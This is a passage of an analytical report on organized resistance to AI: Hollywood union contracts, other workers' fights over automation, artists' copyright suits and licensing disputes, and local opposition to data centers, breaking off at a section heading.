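The union demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use its output as source material, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the union's contract. The studios bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents more than 350 producers. The AMPTP rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology, according to a chart the WGA (2023) prepared for its members. American labor law allowed the studios to refuse because it leaves the choice of technology largely to management.

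The studios' refusal to discuss AI may have done as much as ChatGPT to unite the writers. Goodman said union leaders had until then seen AI as a future problem and only wanted some rules in place before it arrived. Now writers suspected the studios had plans for it. Some felt they had seen this before. Haddon, in *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*, accuses the studios of pretending during the 2007–2008 strike not to understand how the internet would affect film and television. Several studio executives later acknowledged that refusing to discuss AI had been a mistake.

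Goethe-Institut's *Writers Take on AI in Hollywood* describes how union leaders presented the conflict as man versus machine, but a machine is a poor target for an injustice frame. Disconnect's *The act of writing is not typing* (2023) explains the fear more usefully. Writers feared that studios would use AI to take more power from them, whether or not the technology was any good.

SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, joined the writers on strike in July. Writers and actors had last been on strike together in 1960. The actors worried about digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. Studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the copies for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The studios replied that they had offered a consent rule and a guaranteed minimum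 payment. The union said this meant paying once for permanent use, as The Ringer's *Hollywood’s Double-Edged Reckoning With AI* reported. Neither union was trying to ban AI. "We're not here to block AI," SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told MSNBC.

In September four studio chiefs, including Bob Iger of Disney and David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery, came to the WGA's headquarters to negotiate in person. The writers had a deal within days, after a strike of 148 days. The actors stayed on strike until November.

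The writers had good reasons to strike besides AI. By the WGA's account, the studios had also refused to make any counteroffer on minimum staffing or on bonuses for popular streaming shows. The union valued the final deal at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the strike. AI added the fear that there might be no profession left to bargain for, and several writers told Brookings that this fear helped keep them together as their savings ran out.

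### What the writers won

Under the 2023 contract, AI is not a writer and its output is not "literary material". This mainly affects pay. The minimum for an original screenplay for a big-budget film was just over $160,000, while the minimum for a rewrite was about $40,000. Without the clause, a studio could have had a chatbot produce a bad script and paid a writer only the rewrite fee to fix it. With the clause, the studio may still start from an AI draft, but the writer counts as the first writer and receives the full fee and credit.

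The remaining 2023 clauses, which WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists in plain language, are mostly about control:

- A company cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the company's consent and must follow its policies.
- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI or includes AI-generated text.
- Companies must meet with the union to discuss how they use AI and how they intend to use it.
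- The union reserves the right to argue that training AI on writers' work breaks the contract or the law.

The last clause is what remained of the demand for a ban on training. It leaves the dispute over training unresolved, and writers are in an awkward position because studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission. In December 2024 the WGA resorted to writing to the heads of seven companies, asking them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work.

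The 2026 contract keeps the 2023 terms and goes slightly further on training. If a company licenses scripts, or the films and shows made from them, to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union in writing. According to the WGA's summary (2026), the union can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to pay them anything (RedShark News, *No more strikes?*, 2026).

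### What the actors won

The actors' terms are more complicated because AI can replace an actor in several ways. A studio can copy the actor, alter a performance the actor has already given, or invent a performer who resembles nobody in particular, which the contract calls a "synthetic". The table takes the 2023 terms from the union's summary, SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023), and the 2026 changes from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

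| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made while employing the actor | 48 hours' notice before a scan and signed consent. Pay is generally for the days the actor would have worked. Use in another project needs separate consent and pay. | The same protections cover replicas made from ordinary footage, without a scan. Producers need a business reason to ask for a scan. |
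| Replica of an actor not employed on the film | Consent and a negotiated fee, with no minimum | At least the daily minimum, plus residuals where a live actor would earn them |
| Altering a recorded performance | Consent, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted or performed. Routine editing and dubbing are exempt. | "Scripted" means a script the actor received by the last day of performing the scene. From July 2027, dubbing with a replica into another language needs consent. |
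| Synthetic in a human role | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain over payment, if any | The synthetic must add "significant additional value". Damages can exceed what an actor would have earned. |
| Training AI on performances | Regular meetings about payment, if any | Written notice when a producer sells an outside company a license to train a public AI system, and discussion on request |

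Consent is weaker protection than it sounds. In March 2024, SAG-AFTRA told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that "the short answer is yes" when asked whether a producer can turn away an actor who won't agree to a replica. A star can refuse and still get the part, but a background actor who needs the day's pay is in a much weaker position to refuse. Matthew Modine, a board member who opposed the 2023 deal, said "Consent is surrender" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023).

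Synthetics became the main issue in 2026, after the publicity around Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that any production using a synthetic pay the union what a human actor would have cost. According to studio sources cited in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, this "Tilly Tax" was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union settled for the "significant additional value" test, but the contract does not define the phrase. The wording is also fairly soft, since it states what producers intend without flatly promising to keep out synthetics that fail the test.

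Two details make the clause stronger than its critics acknowledge. A producer has to show that the synthetic adds value over both a live performance and a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. This should be hard, because a replica can do almost anything a synthetic can. Crabtree-Ireland also expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is expensive for a production with a fixed shooting schedule. He thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios, and it might until one of them wins a case.

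The 2026 contract also limits the use of replicas during a strike. If using a replica requires consent and the actor could refuse to work, the producer cannot use the replica instead. Without that rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors. The rule does not mention synthetics.

### Why nobody went on strike in 2026

AI had improved greatly since 2023, and video generators had made the actors' fears much less speculative. Yet both unions settled without a strike, and far fewer members voted on the contracts. About 4,700 writers voted, compared with roughly 9,000 in 2023, and 90% approved the deal, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. Among actors, 91.4% voted yes on a turnout of 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*, compared with 78% on a turnout of 38% in 2023,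 according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

Workers fought less in 2026 than in 2023, even though the threat was larger. Hollywood had been losing jobs, and people who are short of work can't easily give up more of it to strike. The writers' health fund was also in trouble. Its in-network costs had grown by 13% a year since 2019, and the WGA made rescuing it a main goal. The deal is projected to bring the fund at least $321 million more, including $280 million in new contributions from the companies. RedShark News infers that the writers gave up stronger AI terms to get this money, which is plausible, though the union has not described it that way.

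*The Hollywood Reporter* also credited new leaders on both sides for the calmer talks, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), which disagrees and argues that union officials simply surrendered. But this time the studios were at least willing to bargain over AI, so the unions had no flat refusal to rally against. The studios most wanted a longer period without strikes, and both unions agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three.

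The length of the contract bothered some members more than any single clause. SAG-AFTRA cannot call a strike over synthetics until 2030, and nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. Critics inside the union also thought the test for synthetics was too vague to restrain the studios. One of them, the actor Chuck Slavin, objected that the deal made AI performers seem normal (Miami Herald, 2026). The Ankler, a Hollywood newsletter, ran a column complaining that the WGA had put off the hard questions about AI in 2023 and should have been leading the debate by now.

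Other opponents hardly mentioned AI. A "Vote No" movement among writers objected to higher health care costs, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). The handful of SAG-AFTRA board members who voted against the actors' deal disliked a merger of two pension funds. Many members may have been satisfied with the AI terms or thought they could not get anything better, and the low turnout is consistent with both explanations.

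### What made the 2023 strikes possible

The writers could blame the studios that employed them and the studios' famous executives. One executive, speaking anonymously, said the plan was to wait until union members started losing their homes. That remark probably won more sympathy for the strike than any argument about language models. In an August 2023 Gallup poll, 72% of Americans sided with the writers and 19% with the studios.

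The remedy was equally specific, since one agreement with one employers' association would cover nearly the whole industry, and a few executives could approve it. The WGA already had members, lawyers, elected leaders and a procedure for calling a strike. Once the actors joined the strike, the studios could film very little.

In 2023, however, AI had not yet replaced many screenwriters, and Goodman himself said it hardly mattered whether it could do so in the short term. The writers were acting on a forecast, just as people who worry about extinction are. But the writers had a deadline, because their contract comes up for renewal only every few years. Jackie Penn, a television writer, thought that waiting for the next contract would be too late. An expiring contract can make a distant danger urgent, as long as the other side in the negotiation can do something about it.

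Organization alone doesn't explain the fight either. The WGA was just as well organized in late 2022, when AI was not among its priorities, and in 2026, when health care came first. The fight also required that members feared AI, that the studios then refused their demands about it, and that members could still afford to stop working.

Writers also had an advantage that few other workers share. The US Copyright Office holds that copyright protects only work created by humans, so a studio that replaced its writers entirely would risk having scripts that anyone could copy. AI was also not yet good enough to replace them, and Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of *BoJack Horseman*, told Brookings that this was why writers had to act while they still had leverage. As AI improves, writers have more reason to strike, but they also become easier to replace, which weakens a strike.

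### Dockworkers, drivers and call centers

The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, had even more leverage than the writers, because a port strike can empty shops across the country while viewers can go months without noticing a writers' strike. In June 2024 the union broke off contract talks over an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, that let trucks through without union labor. It named the companies responsible, the shipping line Maersk and its port operator, APM Terminals. That October about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won raises of 62% over six years. Unlike the writers, who had not won a ban on AI, the dockworkers kept a ban on fully automated equipment in their final contract, which members approved in February 2025. The contract also attached staffing commitments to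 partly automated machines.

Truck drivers have had less success against driverless trucks. The Teamsters union backed a California bill that would have required a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. The legislature passed it in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The Teamsters are a large and powerful union with an obvious grievance, but a firm developing driverless trucks doesn't need union drivers, so a strike would not stop its work. The union had to persuade the governor instead, and he also had to consider other groups' interests.

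Call center workers are in an even weaker position to strike. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a large number of people, but they haven't mounted anything like the Hollywood strikes. Many work for contractors in one country that answer calls for companies in another, so it isn't clear whether to blame the contractor, its client or the maker of the chatbot. Workers who strike may also speed up their own replacement. And because the decline has been spread over nearly three years, through unfilled vacancies as well as layoffs, there is no obvious time to walk out.

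Few of the workers most exposed to AI belong to unions. Brookings reports that unions represented 10% of American workers in 2023, only 6% of those in the private sector, and an even smaller share in the three most exposed industries. Call center staff in the Communications Workers of America are an exception. Their union published principles for bargaining over AI within months of the writers' deal.

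The comparison is imperfect because writers are better known than call center workers and better at telling stories, and because falling employment in call centers may have causes besides AI. Still, all these groups have reason to fear for their jobs, and how much they have won seems to depend on what happens when they stop working.

### Does learning about automation change people's politics?

Fear of automation may not mobilize people by itself. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told some American workers how automation was already affecting jobs and what it might do in the future. They became more convinced that it threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

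This is compatible with the greater demand for political intervention that Battiston and colleagues found, since someone can want the government to act on automation without changing their mind about welfare or immigration. Neither experiment suggests that information alone turns workers into activists.

Actual exposure to automation does seem to affect how people vote, though not in a way that helps campaigns about AI. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that in western European elections, people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots gave more support to radical-right parties and, to a smaller extent, the radical left. Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration and open borders, not robots. Zhang had suspected that workers who lose out to machines may be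 blaming immigrants and foreign competitors instead, but correcting participants' beliefs about automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization.

These experiments gave information to individuals who then went back to their ordinary lives. The writers learned about AI together, a few months before their contract expired, from colleagues who would soon ask them to vote on a strike. A fairer test of job fear would give the same warning to union members shortly before bargaining and to similar workers without a union, then compare what the two groups did.

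## Artists' campaigns over training data

Most novelists and illustrators work for themselves, so they have no employer to strike against, but they can sue over copyright. In January 2023, nearly four months before the screenwriters went on strike, three visual artists sued the makers of AI image generators for training on the artists' work without permission.

Engineers train an image generator such as Stable Diffusion by adding random noise to a captioned picture and having the program predict the noise so that it can recover the picture. After each attempt, they adjust the program's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. After training on billions of pictures, the program can start from pure noise and a written request and produce a new picture. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word in a text. Both need enormous quantities of existing work, and AI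 companies gathered much of it from the internet without asking. Artists call this theft because the companies copied their work, built a product from it, and now sell the product in competition with them.

AI companies reply that a model learns from a book much as a student does. In American law they rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending partly on the copying's purpose and whether it hurts the market for the original. When Giella (2026) reviewed the law in late November in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, the federal courts hadn't settled whether training qualifies as fair use.

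### Theft as an injustice frame

The word "theft" meets most of Gamson's requirements for an injustice frame. It implies that an identifiable company took a named author's work, depriving the author of control over it and the income it might have earned. It also implies what anyone would demand of a thief, which is to give the work back, pay for it, and ask permission next time.

Artists and their lawyers often describe AI training as theft. The novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that when he found an AI system could imitate his plots, he felt as if someone had "stolen" everything he had ever written. At the same hearing, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the nation's history. On October 29, 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a trade body for copyright owners, announced a brief in the litigation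 against OpenAI, and in the announcement it asked the court to stop the "stealing of creative works".

AI companies often don't deny the copying, which helps the artists' campaigns. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, Stability admitted that it had used at least some of Getty's images in training, according to the law firm Milbank. The two sides could then argue about where the copying had happened and whether it was lawful.

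The word "theft" doesn't quite fit what many artists fear. A novelist still has her book after a company copies it. She mostly stands to lose future income, and she could also lose that income to a model trained entirely on licensed books. Similarly, a studio could pay for a million illustrations, train a model on them, and stop hiring illustrators without stealing anything.

### Two lawsuits

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, and they later added Runway AI as a defendant. They proposed a class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, their original complaint alleged that the companies had trained on billions of images scraped from the internet. The complaint also objected to generated pictures "in the style" of particular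 artists.

In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go forward. One radical claim treats the image generator itself as an illegal copy, on the theory that it contains the artists' pictures in some form. If that theory won, a court might do much more than order a payment. But Orrick left open whether the generators do contain the pictures, and the case has moved slowly. In February 2026, the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported, he mostly granted Andersen's own request to postpone the hearing at which he could decide the case without a trial. The hearing moved from November 4, 2026, to February 17, 2027, four years after the artists sued.

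Authors got money sooner, but over pirated copies of their books, not the AI training that most of them complain about. In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. In June 2025 the court ruled that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use but left a jury to decide about the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial*. By August the two sides had agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

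Anthropic paid so much, even though it had won on training, because of how American copyright law sets damages. An owner who registered the copyright in time can claim damages for each work without proving any loss, usually at least $750 and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. The settlement covers 482,460 books, so a jury could have awarded between about $362 million and about $72 billion. At roughly $3,000 a book, Anthropic paid four times the minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum.

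Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Authors give up their claims over its past copying, but they can still sue over what its chatbot produces and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025, onward. Anthropic told the court that neither of the two pirate libraries was in the training data of any language model it has sold (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). If that is right, the largest payment of the campaign over training data was for books that were not used to train any commercial model.

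NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) suggests that the case may be more of a win for AI companies than for publishing. Meta also won a fair use ruling in 2025, because the authors who sued it had not shown that its copying hurt the market for their books. Individual trial judges made these rulings, and other judges can disagree, but a company that buys one copy of each book before training on it now has at least one ruling in its favor.

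### The Human Artistry Campaign and the British exception

Artists have also campaigned to stop governments from weakening copyright law, since lawsuits can enforce the law only as it stands. The Human Artistry Campaign began in March 2023 as an alliance of 40 organizations. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign offers a positive roadmap for AI development* called it an unusual coalition because its members included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, Major League Baseball, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies. One of the seven principles its founders agreed on, in the text published by the photographers' association APA, is that governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI developers.

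In October 2024 the Human Artistry Campaign was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that training AI on creative work without a license is a "major, unjust threat" to the people who made it. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign seeks signatures for AI Training statement* (2024) reported more than 13,500 signatures. On January 22, 2026, the campaign launched a second effort, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", with newspaper advertisements and a declaration from hundreds of American creators. The launch text, which a New York musicians' union reprinted in Allegro as *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), blamed "profit-hungry technology companies" for a "massive rip-off". Despite the angry language, the signatories made the moderate demand that AI companies get licenses, as some already do, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech*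 (2026).

The campaign warned American artists that some members of Congress were considering an exemption for AI training, and it cited Britain as proof that they could stop one. In December 2024 the British government had proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Artists objected that they would have to find every company that might copy their work and refuse each one. In February 2025 more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, Damon Albarn and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose which works they had used, and the House of Commons removed the amendment each time. Parliament passed its data bill in June 2025 without the exemption or the disclosure rule, but the bill required ministers to report back. In March 2026 the government reported that it no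 longer had a preferred option.

In an announcement carried by script.ie (2026), the American campaigners told artists that the musicians had "helped defeat" the exception. The claim is fair but incomplete. Newspapers, record companies and a determined group of peers also fought the exception, and artists won only part of what they wanted. They kept the law as it was, but they still can't find out whose work a company has used, which makes the law hard to enforce.

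### Tools that spoil the data

Some artists have tried to make their pictures useless for training AI. A University of Chicago team led by the computer scientist Ben Zhao released two free programs for this purpose, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Glaze makes changes to a picture that people barely notice but that cause a model to misread the artist's style. Nightshade's changes cause a model to learn false associations, so that enough altered pictures of dogs might make it draw something more like a cat. Glaze is meant to protect whoever uses it, while Nightshade is closer to a strike because it hurts the AI company only if many artists take part.

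Neither program protects pictures that companies have already copied, and in 2025 another group of researchers demonstrated a method for detecting and removing the changes. As protest, though, the programs have one advantage over a lawsuit, because an artist can use them immediately without a lawyer, a union or anyone's permission.

### Why artists could act early

In 2022, an illustrator could see the harm for herself by typing her name into an image generator and looking at the imitations. A bookkeeper whose job might disappear in five years had nothing comparable to look at.

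Artists also had audiences. Members of ABBA, Radiohead and The Cure signed the 2024 statement, along with the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actor Julianne Moore, and their names were enough to make it an international news story (Associated Press, *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure*, 2024). A petition from 13,500 call center workers would probably have received less attention.

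Like the Hollywood unions, artists campaigning over training data could draw on organizations that existed long before AI. The Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details to help the administrator of the Anthropic settlement find nearly 600,000 possible claimants.

The courts gave artists a rarer advantage, a way around Olson's free rider problem. In a class action, a few people sue and the rest of the class shares the benefit. The lawyers work for a share of any winnings, and here their share came to about $101.6 million. The judge allowed each of the authors who led the suit $15,000. One of them, Graeber, had turned down work during the case and told NPR that he was "much poorer for this settlement, ironically." But the suit needed only three such people. The rest of the class just had to fill in a form, and owners claimed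 91.3% of the listed books. By some estimates, fewer than 10% of people usually respond to a class action, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals.

The high claims rate shows how much easier collective action becomes when a court can award damages for a harm that has already happened, which it can't do for a future extinction. The rate is weak evidence of how angry authors are, because filling in a form for $3,000 isn't much of a protest.

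### Do audiences care enough to act?

People seem to like art less when they think a machine made it. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) cites work by Małecki and colleagues, who found that people appreciate a picture less when it is labeled "AI-generated", whatever its quality. This suggests that people value human authorship apart from how the picture looks. It would also help explain why people who hold no copyrights are receptive to the claim that training AI on artists' work is theft, since they already think the artist has made something a machine cannot replace.

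But people give up nothing by rating a picture lower, and there is much less evidence that audiences act on this preference. The 2024 statement came mainly from people who make art rather than buy it. Most of the British adults who told King's College London that they limit their use of AI gave privacy and security as their reasons. A preference for human work is also hard to act on without labels, because a listener who doesn't know a song is synthetic has no reason to skip it.

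The American Federation of Musicians represents 70,000 professional musicians in the United States and Canada. Its autumn 2026 campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, includes a petition for music lovers as well as musicians. Signatures would be better evidence of public support than picture ratings, and canceled subscriptions would be better still. Until somebody measures such behavior, it seems safest to assume that public sympathy mostly helps artists indirectly, by making politicians reluctant to be seen siding against them.

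### Artists who disagree

Artists are much less united than their campaigns suggest. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein reanalyzed the answers of 252 practicing American artists from a 2024 study by Juniper Lovato and colleagues. About 61% agreed that AI art models threaten art workers, but 46% saw the models as a positive development, and 22% held both views. Only 104 saw AI as purely a threat or purely a benefit.

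The researchers also counted how artists combined their views on five subjects, which were threat, usefulness, disclosure, ownership and payment, and found 137 combinations. The most common, held by only 18 artists, is unexpected in a campaign against theft. These artists thought AI was both threatening and useful, wanted disclosure, believed that the artist should own the result, and would have donated their own work as training data.

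Artists who had used the models were nearly three times as likely as the others to see both a threat and a benefit (30% compared with 11%). Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein take this as a sign that experience produces more nuanced opinions, but artists with mixed feelings could equally be more likely to try the models. The survey's larger weakness for this question is its sample, which includes 108 painters but only six illustrators and nine musicians. A painter who sells canvases has less to fear from an image generator than someone who draws book covers, so the survey may well understate how threatened the most active campaigners feel.

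Disclosure was the only demand that most of the artists agreed on, with 81% in favor. It is a better basis for a broad campaign than payment, because no single answer about payment had the support of even a fifth of the artists. The TRAIN Act, a bill in Congress, would let copyright owners find out whether a company had trained AI on their work.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein then compared the artists' answers with 125 news articles, podcasts, legal filings and other public documents about AI art. By their measure, all of the artists' positions on ownership were closest to material about whether AI art is authentic, rather than material about copyright. They conclude that public debate turns specific claims about rights into a vague argument about creativity. I am cautious about this result because the researchers used fixed templates to turn the survey answers into short sentences, which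 naturally resemble one another.

They tested for this with sentences of similar length from the public documents. The gap hardly narrowed, but those sentences did not come from templates.

Some artists have organized on the other side. In September 2023, a group who use AI in their work wrote an open letter to Congress with help from Creative Commons (2023), a nonprofit that promotes free licensing. They wanted lawmakers to hear from artists who benefit from the technology. Creative Commons reported that such artists had faced harassment and death threats. An injustice frame requires an opponent, and artists who use AI are easier to reach than the executives of AI companies.

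### What a license does to a campaign

The Human Artistry Campaign asks for licenses, so every signed license is a success for it. The campaign also cites existing deals as proof that a market for training data can work, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that a license can also restrict how a writer's work appears in a chatbot's answers. But license fees go to whoever owns the rights, who is often not the person who did the creative work.

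The music industry has taken these disputes furthest. In 2024 the major record companies sued Suno and Udio, whose programs generate songs on request. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in 2025, and Warner also settled with Suno, according to PYMNTS. The agreements let the AI companies use licensed music in their models. Universal and Sony are still in litigation with Suno, and their labels filed another suit on September 18, 2026, over 60,202 more recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

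The musicians' union, the AFM, then sued Universal and Warner. In its complaint of July 24, 2026, the AFM (2026) alleged that the labels had paid nothing to the musicians who played on the licensed recordings and had not told the union which recordings they were. Its contract requires payment when a label puts a recording to a "new use", and the union argues that training AI is one. The labels answer that the contract sets no rate for AI, so the matter should be settled in bargaining, not in court. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the union accuses the labels of hypocrisy for suing in the name of human creators and then, once they had their deals, claiming that those creators were owed nothing.

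The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) and the RIAA, the record labels' trade body, both belong to the Human Artistry Campaign. They could share a slogan about theft as long as they were accusing AI companies, but once there was money to divide, musicians had a new target in their allies, the labels.

Book authors had a milder version of the same dispute. By default, an author and a publisher split the Anthropic payment equally if their contract is still in force. At Writer Beware's estimate of $3,127 a book after costs, a hypothetical novelist with three pirated books would get about $1,564 for one still under contract, $3,127 for one whose rights she has recovered, and nothing for one whose copyright her publisher never registered. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 books on the list, expected about $21 million. Many authors were furious that publishers were taking half, although some might have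 received nothing without the publishers' records and registrations.

The court counted only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 books, or less than 0.4% of the list. About 100 of the authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, where they can seek far more than $3,000 a book. Most of the others took the money, and the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. The money didn't necessarily satisfy them. Bartz told NPR that AI companies are using her work to try to put writers like her out of a job. Because foreign companies may ignore American rules, she said, only something like an international non-proliferation treaty makes sense to her, and no license would provide that.

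*EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that using copyright to protect existing gatekeepers helps neither the public nor individual artists. The musicians' lawsuit and Bloomsbury's windfall are good evidence that copyright protects gatekeepers. But half of $3,127 is still more than authors would have received without copyright, and the musicians object to having no share in the licenses, not to the licenses themselves.

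A campaign for licenses therefore tends to break up as it succeeds. Owners who get a good price have less reason to keep fighting, and the people who get little turn on the owners. Those who object to AI training on their work at any price become the smallest group, and they may have more in common with campaigners who want AI development to stop. In September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' request to dismiss the musicians' case. If he refuses, the union may finally be able to see the deals.

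## Local opposition to data centers

The largest organized resistance to AI in 2026 came from people who did not want a data center near them. Few were artists, and jobs were not their main complaint, so they are a good test of the claim that opposition to AI organizes around art and labor.

Residents object to data centers partly because the facilities use a great deal of electricity and often a great deal of water, and because their fans and generators can be noisy. The local utility may also have to build power lines and substations to supply them. Unless regulators make the developer pay for these, the utility recovers the cost from all its customers. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media, as Fortune (2026) reported.

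### How big the opposition is

The best running count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. In spring 2025, its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. A year later, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found groups in 49 states. The table adds figures that Fortune took from the tracker and second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

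| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

These numbers are rough. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2025) noted that permits or new regulations had held up many of the projects in the first report. Several large projects on the "blocked" list had met no local opposition. In those cases, the developer had withdrawn one proposal and submitted a similar one nearby. The number of groups must also depend on how a group is defined, since another Fortune (2026) article put it at 188 only a month before the magazine reported 833. Still, local opposition disrupted more than half of the large projects that the tracker began following in the second quarter.

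In January 2026, 28% of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home. By late October half did, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). In November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a slightly higher figure, and a survey by the climate news site Heatmap found 75% opposed to new ones in their county, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Opposition was higher in the Heatmap survey even though a county is much larger than a three-mile circle, which suggests that wording matters a lot. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), few people said they knew much about data centers, though most expected them to harm the environment and local resources. Opinions that form this fast, among people who say they know little, could change again.

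On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry won one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Other counts list 45 or 46 measures and also give the industry one win. News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) noted that about a dozen communities had still not reported their results late on election night. This may explain the different totals.

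Ohio had 21 of the ballot measures on data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 homes, and five more banned all data centers. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results reflect opinion in those towns more than in the country as a whole.

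### The town that voted the other way

The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. In September 2025 its city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a multibillion-dollar data center. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents then complained about noise, water, air quality, traffic, electricity bills and the loss of the town's character. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, a nonprofit that works with residents on development disputes, published their concerns.

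Opponents had to stop the rezoning, but the council approved it. Fourteen months later, a ballot initiative proposed changing the city charter so that large projects would need an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence. The initiative would not have affected the Applied Digital site, and voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the initiative, objected to calling the result a simple referendum on data centers, and he is probably right. The initiative would have added steps to the approval of unspecified future projects. Some residents may also have come to like the data center, or at least the tax revenue.

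Voters in Granville and Urbana, Ohio, could ban data centers, and they had an organizer, Conserve Ohio. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that this grassroots group, which includes supporters of both parties, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed. Some of these communities were rejecting a project already proposed, while others acted before they faced one because they had seen what happened to their neighbors.

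Even a clear vote against a data center does not always stop it. In one case that Fortune described, construction began a few weeks after residents voted no.

### Why a planning hearing makes action cheap

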